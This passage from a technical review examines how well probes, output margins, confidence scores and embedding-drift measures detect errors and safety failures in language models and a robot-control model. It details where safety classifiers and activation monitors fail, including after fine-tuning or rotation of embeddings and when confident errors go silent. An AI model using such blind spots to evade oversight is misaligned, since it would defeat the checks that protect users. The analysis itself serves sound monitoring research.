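Flagging tokens at random would achieve most of this. Carmichael calculates that random flags would catch 13.0% of all errors where confidence had missed them. This implies that confidence caught about 35% of the errors, because a random 20% of the other 65% is 13%. The probe therefore added 1.9 percentage points over chance, or 2.7 points when both monitors flagged 10% of tokens. Two monitors also flag more tokens in total than one, so a fairer comparison would let confidence alone flag the same number.

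Carmichael also tested the Wikipedia-trained probes on reading comprehension, medical exam questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the probes found 10.9% to 13.4% of the errors beyond those that confidence flagged. Carmichael did not calculate the random baseline for these tasks, and confidence was the more precise monitor at every flag rate. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, close to guessing, on confident false answers to the misconception questions, which are the errors for which a monitor of hidden states would be most useful.

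### A misplaced output threshold

Hidden states look far more informative when compared with a model's final answers than with its probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic questions. Each question lists some premises and asks whether a conclusion follows, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions follow, and the other half were made invalid by a single edit, such as an added negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

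Part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. With the premises removed, a probe still reached 0.817.

Most of the information was also in the output. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES, and this margin had an AUROC of 0.887. Invalid conclusions usually had lower margins, but the margin was positive for every question, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES.

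Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model answers YES to all four and gets half of them wrong. Yet the margin ranks both valid conclusions above both invalid ones, so moving the threshold from 0 to 3.5 would make every answer right. Villuri and colleagues fitted one threshold on 29 of their 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well without labels, but only because they knew half of the conclusions were valid.

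Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The ranking of the questions changed much less.

In larger models of the same family, the threshold was already close to the right place:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
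| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B.

For the smallest model, a wide raw margin did not indicate a correct answer. Its decisions were typically far from being reversed, but half of them were wrong. Ranking answers by margin still separated errors from correct answers well, because the model always answered YES. Its errors were therefore exactly the invalid conclusions, which tend to have lower margins.

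A smaller offset can even change the ranking, making a correct answer look less certain than a wrong one. Suppose the right threshold is 3, a valid conclusion has a margin of 6, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and −1. The model answers YES, YES and NO, so only the second answer is wrong. The third answer looks the least certain because its margin is closest to zero, although it is correct. The distances from 3 are 3, 1 and 4, so the wrong answer is the least certain when measured from the right threshold.

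The offset also depends on the wording of the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, and found that accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted for one phrasing worked only partly for others, so an operator would have to fit a new one whenever the prompt format changes. When the 4B model had to answer with the letters A and B, the margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one option order, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed and no choice of threshold could correct it.

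The probe's lead over the margin was larger on a task about following directions on a grid. For short paths, the probe had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the 0.6B model's margin. For longer paths, both were close to guessing, at 0.581 and 0.538. This suggests that hidden states help most when the model has partly worked out the answer.

When the models wrote their own conclusions, the visible text predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. In the 4B model, ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe of the hidden states. The model often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text alone.

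### How far the last hidden state can move

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure of how easily a small change in the last hidden state $h$ could disturb the next-token prediction. Their Token Constraint Bound is

$$\delta(h) = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\, \lVert w_i - \mu \rVert^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_i o_i w_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight vector in the output layer. The denominator measures how fast the probabilities change as the hidden state moves. The bound estimates how far the state can move before the whole set of probabilities changes by more than $\epsilon$.

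Liu and colleagues interpret a high bound as a secure top prediction, but the formula doesn't measure the distance to a different top token. With only two tokens, whose weight vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the bound is $\epsilon / (\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the top probability. The table uses $\epsilon = 1$, as they do:

| Top probability | Token Constraint Bound | Exact distance to a tie |
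|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 4.6 |

At a top probability of 0.5, the slightest movement can change the top token, yet the bound is 2.8. At 0.9, a movement of 2.2 can change the top token, but the bound is 7.9. The formula assumes that the probabilities keep changing at their initial rate, which holds only for small movements, so values at $\epsilon = 1$ are useful only for comparisons. The hidden-layer margin at the last layer gives the exact distance and takes little more computation.

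A high bound can be a sign of uncertainty. On 309 varied prompts, it correlated at 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size, which is 1 when one token has all the probability and 100 when 100 tokens share it equally. Its correlation with the logit margin was −0.40. When many tokens share the probability, each token's probability changes only slightly as the hidden state moves, so the bound is high although the top token has hardly any lead. But on 360 prompts for which the model was confident, the bound's correlation with the logit margin was 0.62.

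Liu and colleagues also used the bound to choose prompts, mainly for Llama-3.1-8B. They then reworded the questions, changed the examples in the prompt, and recorded the lowest resulting accuracy. Prompts chosen for a high bound as well as accuracy had a worst-case accuracy of 65%, compared with 40% for prompts chosen by the probability of the right answer. An early warning should detect this kind of difference even when average accuracy is almost the same, as it was here (72% and 70%).

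Their other results weaken the case. In a table they call illustrative of the trends they observed, the better prompts also have wider logit margins, so choosing prompts by margin might have worked equally well. In the same table, of two groups of multiple-choice questions, the one with the higher average bound (1,983 compared with 772) had the lower worst-case accuracy (15% compared with 80%). The bound may therefore help to compare prompts for the same questions, but it is a poor guide to which questions are safe.

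A stable prediction can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues took a math problem about how many branches a man trimmed per tree and added the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, while the bound rose from 8.2 to 47 and the logit margin from 3.25 to 5.23. They typically measured the bound just before the final number, after the model had written out its reasoning. By then, a mistake in the reasoning may already have determined the answer, and a high bound would show only that the model is unlikely to give a different one.

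### Warnings before a robot fails

A robot's failure can develop over many steps, which leaves time for a warning. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied OpenVLA, a model that converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it on five simulated tasks, with 20 episodes each, and disturbed the images by covering part of them with a black rectangle, shifting them as if the camera had moved, or changing their colors. The black rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

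Mahato and Ren recorded activations from one layer at each step. They trained a linear probe on episodes with the black rectangle to distinguish the last 20 steps before a failure from steps more than 60 before it. For the evaluation, they shortened the period before failure to 15 steps. Within failed episodes, the AUROC was 0.972 for the probe on layer 16, 0.952 for layer 8 and 0.801 for layer 10. A simpler signal, how much the robot's chosen movements varied when the image changed slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

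On the shifted images, the layer-16 probe reached 0.689 without further training. It had therefore learned to do more than recognize a black rectangle, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing. The color change couldn't provide a second test of transfer because the robot didn't fail in any of the 100 episodes with altered colors. This is surprising, since it failed in 43 of 100 episodes with undisturbed images.

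The high AUROC partly reflects how the experiment was set up. The training and test episodes began from the same simulated positions with the same random seed, so the probe may have recognized familiar situations. The failure times are also uncertain. Software recorded a failure when the robot picked up the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress, and nobody checked these times by hand. If it detected none of these events, the failure time was the end of the episode. For those episodes, a step counter could identify the last 15 steps perfectly.

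Mahato and Ren caution that the activations may contain nothing that the camera images don't already show. A classifier trained on the images alone would test this, but they did not train one. The comparison with varying movements shows only that the probe beats one weak alternative.

### Lead time, false alarms and a simpler baseline

Even with an AUROC of 0.972, most warnings can be false, because the steps just before a failure are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 steps come just before a failure, and a threshold flags 27 of them along with 8% of the rest. That adds about 78 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the flagged steps come just before a failure. The probe's area under the precision-recall curve, which takes this rarity into account, was only 0.352.

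Mahato and Ren also counted warnings on undisturbed images. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of the scores on these images, the layer-16 probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. This is not a proper false-alarm rate, because they set the threshold and counted the warnings on the same episodes. Some warnings may also have been justified, since the robot often fails without any disturbance. But an operator who had to stop the robot three times per episode would soon ignore the monitor.

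The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how often the system fails. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. If half of 1,000 episodes fail, the monitor gives 400 correct warnings and 25 false ones. If only ten fail, it gives eight correct warnings and about 50 false ones. A monitor therefore looks more precise in a test where most episodes fail, like the one with the black rectangle, than it would be in ordinary use.

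Lead time is the time between a warning and the last moment when someone could still prevent the failure. If a robot drops a cup at step 200 but could not have saved it after step 190, a warning at step 185 gives five steps of lead time, not 15. Mahato and Ren note that an episode may time out long after recovery has become impossible, so lead times measured up to the recorded failure can be too long. They recommend testing a monitor on new starting positions and seeds, with a threshold set using separate undisturbed episodes, and reporting false alarms, missed failures and usable lead time.

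A probe that judges one token at a time gives almost no earlier warning than output confidence, because the model computes both in the same forward pass, so the probe is useful only if it finds more errors. A fair test compares monitors at the same false-alarm rate and uses the best available simple signal as the baseline. For a language model, the baselines should include at least the top probability, the entropy and a properly centered margin. For image classifiers trained against attacks, the logit margin alone identifies most vulnerable images. For the robot, the baselines should include the camera images and a step counter. If the simple signals catch 60% of failures and adding the probe raises this to 63%, the hidden states have added three percentage points, even if the probe alone has an AUROC of 0.97.

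## Safety classifiers when the embeddings beneath them drift

Developers often update a language model but keep the safety classifier that screens its text. Many such classifiers are linear probes that take the text's embedding as input, the list of activations that represents the text as a whole. An update can shift the embeddings, which is called drift, while the classifier's boundary stays where it was.

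In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated embedding drift. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two Qwen models, one with 896 activations and the other with 1,024. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and trained a logistic regression on 7,000 comments. They then disturbed the embeddings of 2,000 test comments and applied the unchanged classifier.

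An embedding drift of 0.02 lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues call these confident errors silent failures because monitoring for low confidence does not catch them.

### Confidence without ranking

For a score $s$, the classifier answers "toxic" if $s$ is positive, with confidence $1/(1+e^{-|s|})$. Confidence depends only on the size of the score, while correctness depends on its sign. Suppose drift changes the scores of four comments:

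| Comment | Score before | Confidence before | Score after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic 1 | 3 | 95% | −3 | 95% |
| Toxic 2 | 2 | 88% | 3 | 95% |
| Safe 1 | −2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| Safe 2 | −3 | 95% | −2 | 88% |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% and AUROC from 1 to 0.5, but mean confidence stays at 92%. Large random changes flip the signs of many scores without reducing their magnitudes.

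The 72% is less surprising than it sounds. Once a classifier is guessing, its confidence is about the same on errors as on correct answers, so the figure mostly reflects the share of all its answers that were confident.

An operator could still have noticed the fall in mean confidence. Confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so the average over 2,000 comments has a standard error below 0.006, and a fall of 0.12 is at least 20 times that. The fall would be a clear alarm if the operator ran the same comments before and after the update. On live traffic, a change in the mix of comments could cause the same fall. Confidence would not show which answers were wrong in either case.

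### One degree or thirty-two

Sahoo and colleagues describe a drift of 0.02 as a turn of about 1°. Whether that is right depends on what the 0.02 measures. If we add a vector of length $\ell$ at a right angle to a vector of length 1, the direction turns by $\arctan \ell$. A total shift of 0.02 is therefore a turn of 1.1°. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so

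$$\theta \approx \arctan(\sigma\sqrt{d}).$$

With $\sigma = 0.02$ and 1,000 coordinates, the length is 0.63 and the turn is 32°. The experiment used three kinds of drift, with very different angles at the same nominal size:

| Drift of 0.02 | Change to each embedding | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Independent noise of 0.02 in every coordinate | 31° (896 coordinates) or 33° (1,024) |
| Directional | The same vector of length 0.02 for every comment | 1.1° |
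| Rotation | A partial random rotation | 1.8° |

The main result probably concerns Gaussian drift, because Sahoo and colleagues use its formula to explain why the classifier fails near 0.02. A typical coordinate of a unit vector with 896 entries is 0.033, so noise of 0.02 is 60% as large as the coordinate it disturbs. By comparison, the critical noise of the OLMo probes was about 14 times the typical activation.

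Even at 31°, the formulas don't fully account for the collapse. By Sahoo and colleagues' estimate, the squared score is 2.8 times the variance of the noise. Noise of that size would flip about 5% of decisions, not half. The reported drop is also too abrupt. Drift below 0.01 lowered the AUROC by less than 5%, but drift of 0.028 lowered it to 0.4975. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, noise that lowers the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.80 at a drift of 0.01 should lower it to about 0.72 at 0.02 and 0.68 at 0.028.

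Directional drift should barely change the AUROC. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same number to every score, which leaves their order unchanged apart from a tiny effect of rescaling the embeddings to length 1. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift brought the AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at full strength, so something other than the drift they describe may have contributed.

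They did not test any real model update, and they say that the size of drift in real updates is unknown. They conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic and safe comments about 20% harder to separate, but their instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and their base model had 0.6 billion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

### Probes on models that really changed

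In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to later versions of each model. One version was distilled, meaning it was trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and another was the developer's instruction-tuned model.

A preliminary run also included versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. This training rotated their activations by about 1° or less, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Distillation rotated the average activation by 16° to 38°, a range that includes the Gaussian drift of 31°, but the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. On the instruction-tuned models, the AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027.

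A real update probably does less harm than random noise at the same angle because it moves similar texts in similar ways. Much of the movement then adds nearly the same amount to every score or is in directions the probe does not use. New probes trained on the eight successors scored slightly higher than the original probes had on the base models, so these results do not suggest that instruction tuning made the classes harder to separate.

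A steady AUROC can hide a rise in false alarms, because AUROC measures only how the probes rank prompts, and scores can shift without changing the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more damage. Duan trained probes on two models and six layers to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. The updates included quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, and fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

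| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The cases are not independent, because many probes share the same updated model. Still, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast on another Qwen model, where fine-tuning for refusals lowered the AUROC of standard probes by roughly 8 to 10 points and quantization caused no comparable drop.

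The type of probe mattered as much as the type of update. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information but only 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the information was usually still present, but in a different direction.

Refitting a probe as the model changes doesn't always fully restore its score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, its score still fell to 0.792, so nearly half of the loss remained.

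Duan also tested whether measurements made before an update can predict the damage, a question close to whether margins give an early warning. Predictions based only on the model, update, monitor and layer had a rank correlation of 0.669 with the actual changes. Adding the probe's original performance and related features raised it to 0.681, and then adding the geometry of the activations, including the probe's training margins, raised it to 0.703. Most of the predictive accuracy therefore came from knowing the kind of update and what the probe was meant to detect.

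### Checking the distances between embeddings

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) looks for changes in the distances between embeddings rather than in their distances from a boundary. The method starts with a table $D$ of the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between the embeddings of every pair of inputs. Raju uses such tables to measure two forms of geometric stability.

The unsupervised form, which needs no labels, randomly splits the embedding coordinates into two halves and computes a table of distances between texts from each half. It then takes Spearman's rank correlation between the two tables, averaged over 30 splits. A high value means that both halves give nearly the same ordering of which texts are most similar. The supervised form correlates the table computed from all coordinates with an ideal table, in which the distance is 0 between texts of the same class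 and 1 between texts of different classes.

To detect drift, Raju compares the full tables before and after a change:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \rho_s(D_{\text{before}}, D_{\text{after}}).$$

If three distances change from 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, their order stays the same and the drift is 0. If they change instead to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, the first two swap places and the drift is 0.5. Raju treats this score as part of the unsupervised form, but it compares two sets of embeddings, whereas the split-half score describes only one.

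The supervised form predicted how strongly embeddings respond to steering, measured by adding a multiple of a probe's weight vector to them and recording how far the probe's accuracy falls. Its rank correlation with this response was 0.89 across 69 embedding models on artificial sentences, and 0.96 and 0.97 across 35 models on two standard language tasks. The split-half score reached 0.77 on the artificial sentences but only 0.10 on movie reviews.

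A standard measure of class separation did nearly as well as the supervised form, at 0.89, 0.89 and 0.95, although the supervised form kept some predictive value after Raju controlled for separation. Using the fall in accuracy as the outcome may also favor such measures. With two equally common classes, a large enough shift in the embeddings puts every text into one class and leaves accuracy at 50%, so the size of the fall partly reflects the probe's initial accuracy.

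### How early the drift score responds

Raju compared the drift score with two existing measures. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pairwise similarities in two sets of embeddings and gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Procrustes distance rotates one set to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch.

Across 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average drift was 25.1% by Raju's score and 12.9% by CKA. These percentages are on different scales, so the larger one is not necessarily the more accurate. To see which gave an earlier warning, Raju added increasing noise to the embeddings of 26 models and set an alarm at 5% for each measure:

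| Measure | Average noise level at the alarm | False alarms when accuracy fell by less than 1% | Rank correlation with accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's drift score | 0.123 | 7.3% | 0.927 |
| CKA | 0.136 | 7.3% | 0.937 |
| Procrustes | 0.040 | 44% | 0.935 |

The drift score crossed 5% before CKA did in 19 models, and both crossed it at the same noise level in the other seven. But this lead depends on using the same threshold for both. At a noise level of 0.10, when accuracy had fallen by only 0.4%, the average drift score was 5.4% and the average CKA score was 3.9%. With a threshold just below 4%, CKA would have raised the alarm about as early. On models modified with LoRA, the AUROCs for detecting damage were nearly equal, at 0.990 for the drift score, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA.

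The accuracy in these tests came from five-fold cross-validation, apparently with new classifiers fitted to the noisy embeddings. The tests therefore show when the embeddings are losing information, not when a classifier trained on the original embeddings would stop working.

Large changes in the geometry of a model's representations can accompany a safety failure. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes Granite Guardian, a model that screens for harmful content, after fine-tuning on harmless data. Its refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar representations are, fell to zero.

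### Changes that margins and distances miss

Raju says the drift score is sensitive because geometric stability can change when the embeddings rotate. That is true of the split-half score, but *Geometric Stability* (2026), Raju's paper introducing the measure, points out that rotation leaves a full table of cosine distances unchanged. The drift score uses full tables, so it cannot detect a rotation shared by all the embeddings.

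Suppose toxic comments lie at (1, 0) and safe ones at (−1, 0), and a probe classifies them by the sign of the first coordinate. Every comment has a margin of 1. Without labels, an operator can see how far each comment is from the boundary but not whether it is on the correct side.

| Change to the embeddings | Probe's AUROC | Distance from the probe's boundary | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turn by 90° | Falls from 1 to 0.5 | Falls from 1 to 0 | 0 |
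| All turn by 180° | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 1 | 0 |
| Strong independent noise | Falls | Can stay wide | Rises |
| Rearrangement in directions the probe does not use | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Can rise |

A fixed probe's distances from its boundary can thus miss strong noise, which the drift score detects. They also miss rearrangements elsewhere in the embeddings, which may matter to other classifiers. Neither the distances nor the drift score detects the half turn, but comparing each embedding directly with its old version would.

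Overall similarity also doesn't reliably show whether a particular direction has been preserved. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six language models by fitting a rotation to the embeddings of 600 unlabeled sentences. More flexible mappings matched those embeddings better but transferred the probes less well.

The simplest check is to run the old classifier on a small labeled test set after every update to the embedding model. With 100 toxic and 100 safe comments, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a fall from 0.85 to 0.50 would be unmistakable. The toxicity labels can be reused because they describe the comments, which don't change. A probe that predicts the model's own behavior, such as whether it will change an answer to agree with the user, needs new labels because an update can change that behavior.

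Such a test covers only the model in its current state. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass behavioral tests and a fixed internal probe even though small internal changes can easily make it unsafe.
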